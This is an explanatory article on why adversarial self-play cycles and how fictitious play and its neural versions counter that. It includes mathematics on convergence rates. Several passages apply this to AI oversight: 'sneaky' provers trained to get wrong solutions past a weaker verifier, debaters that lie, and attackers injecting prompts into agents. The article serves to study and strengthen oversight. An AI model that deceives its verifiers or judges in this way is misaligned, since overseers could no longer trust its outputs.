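# Training against past opponents to stop cycling in adversarial self-play

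## Why do two models trained against each other go round in circles?

Adversarial self-play trains AI models by competition. Two models, or two copies of one model, play against each other many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts each towards whatever won. The method produced expert programs for backgammon, chess and Go. Researchers have since applied it to language models, with one model learning to attack, mislead or criticise while the other learns to defend, check or answer. The method is convenient because the practice gets harder as the players get better, so nobody has to write a curriculum.

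Cycling is a known fault of adversarial self-play. A model that trains only against its opponent's newest version can lose its ability to beat older ones. The opponent then goes back to an old trick, the model relearns the answer, and the two can repeat this indefinitely without either becoming harder to beat. The usual remedies train the model against saved copies of earlier opponents or against a mixture of them. The oldest, fictitious play, dates from 1951. A much more elaborate one is the league of competing agents that DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II. How much any of these remedies can help depends on which of two quite different causes is behind the cycling.

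### Provers, verifiers and debaters

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a strong but untrusted model, the prover, against a weaker trusted one, the verifier. The verifier learns to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover learns to make the verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. Their competition tests the verifier's soundness, which is its ability to reject wrong claims, including those written to fool it.

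Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models and school mathematics. Their prover writes whole solutions and plays one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, where it is the verifier's real opponent, for wrong ones that do.

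*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two debaters receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a version in which a generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues against the solution, and a weaker language model, frozen throughout, judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single network plays both parts under different prompts, so the "two models" of adversarial training can share all their weights.

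Irving and colleagues' debate is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues' rewards add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from each player's reward would not change either player's incentives, so the theory of zero-sum games still applies. The prover-verifier game is zero-sum only when the prover is defending something false.

### Best responses and equilibrium

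A strategy, or policy, is a complete rule for playing. A trained model's strategy is whatever its current weights produce. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest when the opponent's strategy is held fixed. A pure strategy makes the same choice every time, while a mixed strategy chooses at random among pure ones with set probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing alone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives these definitions and also defines the ε-Nash equilibrium, a looser version that suits neural networks better, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing alone.

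Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's strategy stays fixed. In a zero-sum game, this sum is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how two players can go round in circles when each plays the best response to the other's latest move. Ann plays rock, so Ben switches to paper. Ann answers with scissors and Ben with rock, then Ann with paper and Ben with scissors, and Ann returns to rock. Each switch beat the move it answered, but after six switches neither player has made any progress. The equilibrium is for both to play each move at random a third of the time, since no reply does better than break even on average against that mixture.

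*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains which games produce cycles. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f and the result of v against w is the difference f(v) − f(w). In such a game, if each new player beats the one before it, it also beats all the earlier ones. In a cyclic game, a player that beats some opponents must lose to others. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. Cycles often arise where players move at the same time or hide information, as in poker and StarCraft. The theorem covers only games in which both players choose from the same strategies, which a prover and a verifier do not, but asymmetric games can also cycle.

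Neural networks can behave as Ann and Ben did. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) trained networks to play ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints, which are frozen copies of the network from successive points in training, and played them all against one another. Under plain self-play, each checkpoint tended to beat the one just before it, but wins and losses alternated against checkpoints further away. These results come from a single training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative of many.

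### A verifier that can look for only one error

The same thing can happen in a small oversight game. A prover writes wrong solutions and hides one of two errors in each. Error A might be an arithmetic slip, and error B a case the argument leaves out. The verifier has time to look for only one kind. It catches an error with probability 0.9 if it looks for the right kind and 0.2 if it does not.

| Chance of catching the error | Prover hides A | Prover hides B |
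|---|---|---|
| Verifier looks for A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Verifier looks for B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

For example, a verifier that looks for A might catch a prover that hides A at a rate of 0.9. Training moves the prover to B, and the catch rate drops to 0.2. Training then moves the verifier to B, which restores the rate to 0.9. The prover goes back to A and the rate falls again, then the verifier follows, and both models are where they began after four updates. Each update changes the catch rate by 0.7 in favor of the model being trained, but the rate would keep swinging between 0.9 and 0.2 for as long as training continued.

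To find the equilibrium, let the verifier look for A with probability p. A prover that hides A then gets caught with probability

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p,

and a prover that hides B with probability

0.2p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.7p.

The prover will pick the error with the lower catch rate, so the verifier does best by making the lower rate as high as possible. That happens when the two rates are equal, at p = 0.5, where both are 0.55. By the same algebra, if the prover hides A half the time, the verifier catches 0.55 of the errors whatever it looks for. Any other proportion lets the verifier catch more.

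The exploitability of a pair of strategies in this game is 0.7 times the sum of two distances: how far the verifier's probability of looking for A is from one half, and how far the prover's probability of hiding A is from one half. All four positions in the cycle score 0.7, the highest value possible, so the models never get closer to equilibrium. Over a full cycle the verifier spends half its time on each error, which is the equilibrium mixture, but no single checkpoint plays that mixture. Hernandez and colleagues found something similar. As a population, the checkpoints from plain self-play did surprisingly well against those from more careful methods, probably because the cycling network had quickly produced rock, paper and scissors, and almost any policy in that game is some combination of these.

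Reaching equilibrium would stop the cycle, but it wouldn't guarantee useful behaviour, which also depends on the design of the game. A verifier that catches 55% of the errors still lets nearly half of them through. Anil and colleagues point out that in the prover-verifier game, a verifier that ignores the prover altogether can be part of a Nash equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore counts a debate protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of its game leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

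### A verifier that could have learned both

Suppose instead that a single verifier can learn to look for both errors and catch either with probability 0.9. This broad verifier is at least as good as the narrow ones against every prover, and a prover facing it gains nothing by switching, so nothing in the game itself causes a cycle any more.

Training can still produce a cycle. While the prover hides only A, the broad verifier and the verifier that looks only for A both have a catch rate of 0.9. The reward therefore gives the verifier no reason to keep its ability to find B, and further updates can erode it. Once that ability is gone, the prover switches to hiding B and the catch rate drops to 0.2. The verifier then learns to find B while its ability to find A decays, so the chart looks just like the earlier one.

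Two models trained against each other can go round in circles for two reasons. One is strategic cycling, where they keep returning to earlier strategies because each strategy beats the last but none beats all the others. The other is forgetting, where a model loses skill against an earlier opponent even though one policy could handle both the old opponent and the new one.

Much of the literature doesn't distinguish cycles caused by forgetting from cycles that arise because no single strategy beats all the others. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of its StarCraft II program, explains forgetting with rock-paper-scissors. But a player who switches from paper to scissors loses to rock because no single move beats both rock and paper, and practice can't fix that. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes "cyclic learning"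 in agents that face prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material that the agent reads. In its example, an agent learns to resist attack pattern A, forgets how to resist pattern B, and has to relearn it when the attacker goes back to B. That is forgetting, unless resisting A somehow makes an agent worse at resisting B. The bad cycle that Irving and colleagues imagined for debate is also forgetting, since a debater can be honest and still know how to expose a lie. In that cycle, both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then one of them starts lying and wins for a while.

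Rehearsing on old provers' solutions cures the verifier's forgetting. If a share s of its training solutions comes from old provers that hid B and the rest contain A, the verifier that looks only for A catches 0.9 − 0.7s of them, while the broad verifier still catches 0.9. With a fifth of the solutions from old provers, the gap is 0.14, so training now rewards keeping both skills. Any share above zero gives the broad verifier some advantage, the exact mixture matters little, and the newest checkpoint is the one to use.

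Training against past provers helps much less when the verifier can look for only one error. Suppose that 60 per cent of the past provers hid A. Looking for A catches 62 per cent of their errors and looking for B catches 48 per cent, so the best response to the entire history is to look for A every time. A new prover then hides B and is caught only 20 per cent of the time. Even a history split exactly in half does not help the newest checkpoint, because every way of dividing attention then catches 55 per cent and training does not favour the even split. The gain has to come from another method, such as keeping several verifiers and drawing one at random for each solution, or training a single model to imitate their average. The guaranteed catch rate cannot exceed 55 per cent, however much history is used.

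Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases, because a broad verifier loses some accuracy on each error. Suppose it catches each error with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. The narrow verifier now scores higher against a prover that hides only A, so training against the newest prover replaces the broad verifier with the narrow one, even though the broad one would guarantee 0.8 against any prover. Adding old opponents prevents this if they supply enough of the training errors. When their share is s, the narrow verifier scores 0.9 − 0.7s, which falls below 0.8 once s exceeds one seventh, so 10 per cent old errors is too few and 20 per cent is enough. If the broad verifier caught fewer than 0.55 of the errors, a random choice between narrow verifiers would be the better defence and the cycle would be strategic again.

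A model's size can therefore determine which kind of cycle it is in. Irving and colleagues made the related point in a footnote that limited capacity can make a game with no hidden information behave like one that has it. This matters for oversight because verifiers and judges are often deliberately small, to stand in for a human who is weaker than the system under review.

A fairly simple experiment can distinguish the two cycles, which look alike on a training chart. Researchers can freeze provers from both phases, train a fresh verifier on their combined solutions, and measure how often it catches each kind of error. If it does well on both, the original verifier was forgetting.

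Ordinary measures of strength can miss cycling. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimated forgetting by the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over time. Plain self-play reached a high Elo rating, which measures general strength from match results, but still forgot more than the methods that used past opponents. A low score on the forgetting measure shows that an old opponent wins again, but not whether one policy could have beaten all the past versions.

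### Training against the past

The remedies all train a model against a probability distribution over past opponents, instead of against its newest opponent. They usually save checkpoints in a pool and draw one for each game.

Training against past opponents requires choosing which ones to keep. When Hernandez and colleagues trained a network against its whole history, each checkpoint beat most of its predecessors and the cycling disappeared. When they used only the more recent half, policies from just before that window beat the current one. Keeping every checkpoint is safer in a game prone to cycling, but the pool then fills up with weak early versions.

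The weighting of opponents in the pool also matters. Hernandez and colleagues also tried a rule that kept every checkpoint but favoured recent ones, and the cycles came back. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against past versions. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the purpose was to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

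The last question is whether both sides should train against past opponents. Wang and colleagues do this only for the defending agent, which faces attackers drawn evenly from all earlier checkpoints. Their attacker always faces the newest agent, so that it looks for new attacks instead of winning easily against outdated defences. Kirchner and colleagues likewise train each new verifier on a balanced mixture of earlier provers, while the prover plays against the current verifier. Giving only the defender past opponents makes sense if its problem is forgetting. But in the game where a verifier can look for only one error, the verifier keeps switching between A and B as the balance of past provers shifts, and a prover that responds to the newest verifier still gets past it four times in five.

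## Does answering the opponent's average play reach equilibrium, and how fast?

Fictitious play is the oldest method of training against the past and the best understood mathematically. Each player records everything the opponent has done and plays the best response to the whole record. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report, and published it in 1951, as a way for a computer to solve zero-sum games. Linear programming now solves small games more efficiently, but it needs a table with the result of every strategy against every other. Fictitious play needs only best responses, and training a network against a fixed set of opponents gives an approximate best response.

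In every zero-sum game, the average of each player's past strategies approaches equilibrium, but it can take an extremely long time. The newest strategy often does not approach equilibrium.

### The rule and the guarantee

Let A be the table of payoffs, where A_ij is what the row player wins from the column player when they choose options i and j. The vectors x_t and y_t count how often the row player and the column player have chosen each option in the first t rounds. In the next round,

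the row player chooses the option i with the largest entry in A·y_t,

the column player chooses the option j with the smallest entry in Aᵀ·x_t,

and each player adds one to the count of the option it chose. The entries of A·y_t are scores: each one is the total that an option would have earned against everything the column player has done so far. The average strategies are x_t/t and y_t/t. If two options have the same score, a tie-breaking rule picks one.

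The usual measure of progress is the duality gap. For a row strategy p and a column strategy q, it is

gap(p, q) = max_i (A·q)_i − min_j (Aᵀ·p)_j.

The first term is the most the row player could win against q, and the second is the least the column player could lose against p. Their difference is the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, so the duality gap is another name for exploitability.

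Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap of the average strategies shrinks to zero in every zero-sum game, whatever the starting point and the tie-breaking rule. Her proof uses induction, removing one row or column of the table at a time. If every option is a best response at some point during a long stretch of play, the scores cannot have drifted far apart. If some option never is, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, for which the result already holds.

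The proof also guarantees a rate of convergence, though a very slow one. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) states it as a gap of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds of a game with m rows and n columns. If each player has ten options, this is t^(−1/18), so halving the gap could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

Robinson's theorem assumes that each player answers the other's average play, so it doesn't cover the one-sided training of Wang, Li and colleagues, in which only the defender faces past opponents.

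### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They then make the same move in every round, so one record is enough for both. A move's score is the number of recorded moves it beats minus the number it loses to.

| Round | Move | Count of rock, paper, scissors | Scores of rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
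| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 |

The players still cycle from rock to paper to scissors, but each run of one move is two rounds longer than the one before: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After round 9, rock has a score of 2 and paper has −4. Each round of rock adds one to paper's score and leaves rock's unchanged, so the players choose rock seven times before paper's score passes rock's. When they next return to rock, its score is 4 and paper's is −8, so they play it thirteen times.

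Meanwhile, the average approaches one third for each move. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact formulas for the count of each move. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and after 90,000 they are 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200.

The speed follows from the lengths of the runs. The first n runs take 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² rounds. Every three runs raise the highest score by 2, so after n runs it is about 2n/3. Because the two players have identical records, the gap is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds, or about

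(4n/3) / n² = 4/(3n) = 4/(3√t).

The gap therefore shrinks as t^(−1/2). It is 0.44 after 9 rounds and 0.044 after 900, and it falls to 0.01 after roughly 18,000.

The newest strategy makes no such progress. In round 901 both players choose rock, as they did in round 1, and they go on choosing it for 61 rounds, during which an opponent who plays paper would beat them every time. Training against the whole history has made the cycle slower without making the current policy harder to beat. After 90,000 rounds, a run of the same choice lasts 601 rounds, and a researcher who looked only at those rounds would wrongly think the policy had settled.

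To benefit from fictitious play, one therefore has to use the average policy, either by drawing an old policy at random for each game or by training one network to imitate the mixture. Likewise, when the verifier that can check for only one of two errors is trained by fictitious play, its average approaches an even split between them, but its newest version still checks for only one.

Even the average need not settle on one mixture. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) considers games in which a player has a whole range of equilibrium strategies. Suppose the row player wins 1 for matching the column player's choice of two options and nothing for a mismatch, but the column player can also concede 1/4 to avoid the contest. Any row strategy that plays the first option between a quarter and three quarters of the time is then an equilibrium strategy. Moon proved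 that if the average starts outside the range in such games, it approaches the range but keeps drifting and never converges to a point in it, under any tie-breaking rule. The drift does no harm because the gap still goes to zero, but researchers should check for convergence by measuring the gap rather than waiting for the mixture to stop changing.

### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's bound allows fictitious play to be far slower than it is in rock-paper-scissors, but in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. The conjecture looks plausible in hindsight, because closely related learning methods achieve that rate and a continuous-time version of fictitious play is faster still, with a gap of order 1/t. For more than fifty years nobody proved the conjecture or found a counterexample.

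In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) in a game where each player chooses one of n options and the row player wins 1 if the choices match. This rate depends on the number of options in much the same way as Robinson's bound. They build a slow run of the three-option game from a slow run of the two-option game, and so on for larger games. At each step, one player repeats a single option while the other evens out how often it has played each of the others, and then both play the smaller game on those remaining options.

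This result requires many exact ties, each broken in the way that slows convergence most. Karlin's formulation allowed such tie-breaking, but no sensible program would use it. When Daskalakis and Pan broke ties at random in simulations, the rate again looked like t^(−1/2).

A weaker conjecture therefore survived, in which the players break ties by a fixed rule or at random. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, proved the t^(−1/2) rate for the game that Daskalakis and Pan had used, and for versions of it in which the payoff for matching depends on the option, provided that each player breaks ties in a fixed order. The arithmetic resembles that of rock-paper-scissors. Play alternates between two kinds of phase. Over each pair of phases, the total gap (before dividing by t) grows by at most a constant, and each pair lasts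 at least as many rounds as the total gap at its start. The total gap therefore grows at most as the square root of the number of rounds.

Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same rate for larger versions of rock-paper-scissors. In these games the moves form a circle, each move beats one neighbour and loses to the other, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. The result holds for any way of breaking ties, as long as both players start with the same strategy. The proof relies on the players cycling round the circle in a regular order.

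Wang disproved the weaker conjecture in 2025 with a game that has ten options per player. Its gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), and no ties occur after the first round, so a better tie-breaking rule cannot help. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono constructed, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game whose gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. So no single power of t bounds the gap for all zero-sum games. They developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, and formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

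### How a game can slow its players down

In rock-paper-scissors, the highest score rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly because the runs get longer. The gap is twice the highest score divided by the number of rounds, so this slowdown shrinks it. The gap can stay high in a game that repeatedly sends the players back to the early part of the process, where the score rises quickly.

Wang's game does this with three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players cycle through the copies, spending a long time in each. While they play one copy, the payoffs linking it to the other two undo the progress made in those, so the players return to each copy almost as if they had never played it. Stage q lasts about q² rounds and raises the highest score by about q. After q stages, the players have played about q³ rounds and the highest score is about q². The gap is then about q²/q³ =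 1/q, or t^(−1/3) after t rounds.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono repeat this construction without needing several copies each time. To slow down an existing game, they add one option that becomes the best response only after a long stretch of the old game, and two groups of options that are played next. The first group lowers the old options' scores and the second raises them, until the differences between them are the same as at an earlier stage. The players then repeat much of the old game with every score higher than before. The payoffs stay fixed throughout, and the players only answer each other's record. In the game for a given k, q stages take about q^k rounds and raise the highest score to about q^(k−1), so the gap is again about 1/q.

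The difference between these rates is large. The table ignores the constants in front of each rate.

| k | Options per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 11 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

But the constants matter a great deal. When all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the gap approaches 0.11·t^(−1/2) in the game with 4 options and 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹·t^(−1/3) in the game with 11 options. By these formulas, the 11-option game has the smaller gap until about round 10⁵⁷, even though its gap shrinks at a slower rate. In the game with 20 options, the first stage alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. Abernethy and colleagues note that these extreme numbers come from cautious choices in the proof and may not be necessary.

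The counterexamples settle what anyone can guarantee for all games, but they give little reason to expect such slow convergence in a game that wasn't designed to produce it. But no one has a general test for which games converge at the t^(−1/2) rate. The games known to do so have a very regular structure, and there is no particular reason to think that a contest between two language models shares it.

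### Faster variants

Even t^(−1/2) is slow if every round requires training a new model. After 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, which would mean training 100 best responses for each side, the gap is still 0.14. Several recent variants are designed to reach a rate of 1/t, which would be the best possible for a method that averages all rounds equally, because one more round changes the average by only about 1/t.

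Optimistic fictitious play is a very small change to fictitious play in which each player counts the opponent's latest move twice when choosing a response. The extra weight makes the players switch before they overshoot. In rock-paper-scissors, with the same start and tie-breaking as before, the moves are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, which leaves the counts level after six rounds. The players then repeat paper, scissors, rock, so the counts are level again every three rounds. The highest score never exceeds 1, so the gap is at most 2/t.

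Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, proved the 1/t rate for games with two options per player and a single equilibrium that uses both. For larger games they have only experiments. In random games with 50 options, averaged over 100 random starts, the gap after 10,000 rounds was about 0.018 for ordinary fictitious play and 0.0013 for the optimistic version. They also tested taking turns, which is common when researchers train two models against each other. In matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ, this gives no better rate than t^(−1/2) from nearly all starting points. The game between a prover with two errors to hide and a verifier that can look for only one is matching pennies with different payoffs.

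*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) introduces a second variant, in which each player works out what the opponent would do next under the ordinary rule, adds that move to the opponent's record, and answers the extended record. The paper proves the 1/t rate for rock-paper-scissors and its four-move version, and for a family of games in which each option improves on the last. The method takes two best responses per round, so it should be compared with ordinary fictitious play at an equal number of best responses. On 1,000 random games with 30 options, it did better about half the time after six best responses, and practically always after 130. The advantage is therefore least certain at the small numbers of rounds that are practical in neural training. In tests with neural networks on two simple video games, with eleven policies in each population, anticipation made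 the policies less exploitable in one game and made no difference in the other.

Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest best response a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the average. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that makes the gap smallest. If the weight is unrestricted, this method can get stuck. Starting from pure rock, the best first step leads to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses, and if the tie-breaking rule picks paper, the best weight to give it is zero, so play stops well short of equilibrium. Markakis and Santorinaios avoid this by setting a small minimum weight, and they prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. However, finding the best weight means computing the gap for many possible mixtures. This takes little computation when the whole payoff table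 is known, but if each best response is a trained network, the search could take more computation than it saves by reducing the number of rounds.

None of the three variants fixes the newest strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimistic variant's newest strategy eventually changes every round, and a best-responding opponent can still beat it every time.

### When the rewards do not cancel

Robinson's theorem applies only to zero-sum games and to games that become zero-sum after harmless adjustments. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it was unclear whether fictitious play converges in other games until 1964, when Lloyd Shapley discovered a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which it never converges to a Nash equilibrium.

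In one form of Shapley's game, Ann and Ben each choose 1, 2 or 3. Ann scores a point if the numbers match, and Ben scores a point if his number is the next one after hers, with 1 coming after 3. Otherwise neither scores. At equilibrium both choose at random. If they instead use fictitious play, start with 1 and 1, and switch only when another number has a strictly higher score, Ben moves to 2, Ann follows, Ben moves to 3, and they keep cycling this way. The successive pairs of choices last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds.

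In rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so any one run becomes a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game, each run is eventually about one and a half times as long as the last. Each run therefore makes up about a third of the history by the time it ends, and pulls the average so far towards one choice that the averages never settle.

With this pattern of play, one player or the other scores in every round, whereas at equilibrium, in a third of the rounds neither would score. Two models in such a game could therefore earn good rewards throughout training without getting any closer to equilibrium.

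Some rewards that break the exact balance don't cause this problem. Suppose two debaters compete for a fixed prize and one also receives a penalty for the length of its own statements. The rewards no longer add up to a constant. But adding the amount of the penalty to the other debater's reward would make the game constant-sum again, and it wouldn't change what that debater should do, because that debater has no control over the length. Robinson's theorem therefore still applies. This argument fails if the opponent can affect the penalty, for instance by raising points that take a long time to answer.

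The more serious case is a reward that depends on what both models do and that both want to increase. The prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues has one, since the prover is the verifier's opponent in its sneaky role and its partner in its helpful role. Moon lists several kinds of game outside the zero-sum class in which fictitious play converges, including those where the players have identical interests. Convergence is therefore guaranteed for pure conflict and for pure agreement, but neither guarantee covers a game that mixes the two. Robinson's theorem gives no assurance that the averages in prover-verifier training would settle, even if both models trained against their opponent's full history and found perfect best responses. Shapley's example doesn't show that they would keep swinging, only that convergence can fail outside the zero-sum class.

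## How do neural networks train against past versions of their opponent?

In fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past choices and picks the option that scores best against them. Neither step carries over directly to neural networks. A network's strategy is spread over thousands or millions of weights, so players can't count it as they would a choice between rock and paper, and poker has too many strategies to list and compare.

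Researchers approximate both the best response and the average opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) trained an extra network to imitate the average of a player's past strategies. Today, it is more common to keep old checkpoints in a pool and draw one as the opponent for each game.

### Approximating the best response

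Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, adjusting it towards actions that led to reward. It can find an approximate best response because an opponent that doesn't change is just another part of the environment. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, write this out. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s while the opponent takes action b with probability π(b | s). The chance that the game moves to state s′ is then

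P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

While π stays fixed, the left-hand side is an ordinary set of transition probabilities, and the learner faces a single-player problem. If the opponent is learning too, these probabilities shift during training. Freezing the opponent for one game or many removes most of that shift.

The result is only roughly a best response, because training stops early and includes random exploration. Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that a generalised form of fictitious play keeps similar convergence guarantees when the best responses are approximate. Heinrich and Silver added random noise to the exact best responses in a simulation of fictitious play. More noise made the strategies more exploitable, but they kept improving at every noise level tested.

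### Approximating the average opponent

Suppose a learner with policy π has to train against a mixture of K checkpoints with weights w₁ to w_K. Its expected score against the mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores against the members:

v(π, mixture) = w₁·v(π, π₁) + … + w_K·v(π, π_K).

A training program can therefore draw checkpoint k with probability w_k before each game and use it for the whole game. Over many games, the learner faces exactly the averaged strategy, although no single network plays it.

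The program has to keep the same past opponent for the whole match. Suppose a match is two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the pool holds one checkpoint that always plays rock and one that always plays paper. If the program draws a checkpoint once per match, a learner that sees rock in the first round can win the second with paper. If the program draws again before the second round, rock is followed by paper half the time, so the learner is training against an opponent that switches moves, which neither checkpoint does.

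Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, point out that a pool used in this way is a mixed strategy. By a result known as Kuhn's theorem, a single policy that randomises move by move can reproduce any mixed strategy, as long as the player remembers everything it has seen and done. So one network could in principle play the average. But its probabilities are not the plain average of the checkpoints' probabilities. Each checkpoint counts in proportion to how likely its own earlier moves were to lead to the present situation:

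σ(a | s) = Σ_k w_k·x_k(s)·π_k(a | s) / Σ_k w_k·x_k(s),

where x_k(s) is the product of the probabilities that checkpoint k gave to its own moves on the way to s. For example, take two poker checkpoints with equal weight. The first plays its way into a certain betting position with probability 0.9 and always bluffs there, while the second does so with probability 0.1 and never bluffs. The plain average would bluff half the time. The mixture bluffs in that position 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent, of the time.

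Averaging the checkpoints' weights doesn't work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Even two networks that play identically can average to one whose output doesn't depend on the state of the game. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network returns zero for every input.

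### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced fictitious self-play in 2015. It replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning and the exact average strategy with supervised learning from records of play. Heinrich and Silver's neural version gives each player two networks and two memories.

The best-response network estimates how much reward each action will bring and usually picks the highest, with an occasional random move for exploration. The average-policy network learns to imitate what the player's own best-response network has done over the whole of training. Training repeats these steps:

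1. Before each game, each player chooses its best-response network with probability η, the mixing parameter, and otherwise its average-policy network. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1.
2. The player uses that network for the whole game and saves every step (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in its first memory, which holds only recent play.
3. If the best-response network was playing, the player also saves each situation and action in its second memory.
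4. The player trains the best-response network on the first memory and the average-policy network on the second.

The mixing parameter η is needed because the two networks train on different kinds of play. The best-response network learns to respond to its opponents' average strategies, so the opponents have to play those averages. But if every player always did that, none would generate examples of best-response play for the average-policy network to imitate. With η at 0.1, a player uses its average strategy in nine games out of ten and its best response in the tenth, which provides new examples. Its opponents therefore face a mixture tilted slightly towards its latest best response, much like the variants of fictitious play that anticipate the opponent's next move.

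The second memory is a reservoir, a store with room for M examples. Once it is full, the program adds the nth example with probability M/n, replacing a stored example chosen at random. Each of the n examples, old or new, then has probability M/n of being in the store. This gives all past strategies equal weight, as fictitious play requires. Recording whole games also provides the weighting by x_k(s), because a strategy that often reaches a position contributes more examples from it.

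This method doesn't need to save old networks. Each player condenses its past strategies into one average policy, which the other players play against. The final network plays this average policy, so it avoids a problem with ordinary fictitious play, where the newest strategy may remain easy to beat.

Heinrich and Silver first tested the method on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Exploitability fell to 0.06, a level that exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. Training diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent play, and a reservoir that favoured newer examples gave noisy results. Raising η to 0.5 made progress stall.

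Heinrich and Silver also trained players that always used their best-response networks, while a second network learned each player's average strategy without affecting play. Neither the current strategy nor the average approached equilibrium. They attributed this to the players' games being too similar and covering too few situations. Averaging a player's strategies after training was therefore not enough in this game, and the players had to play against the averages during training.

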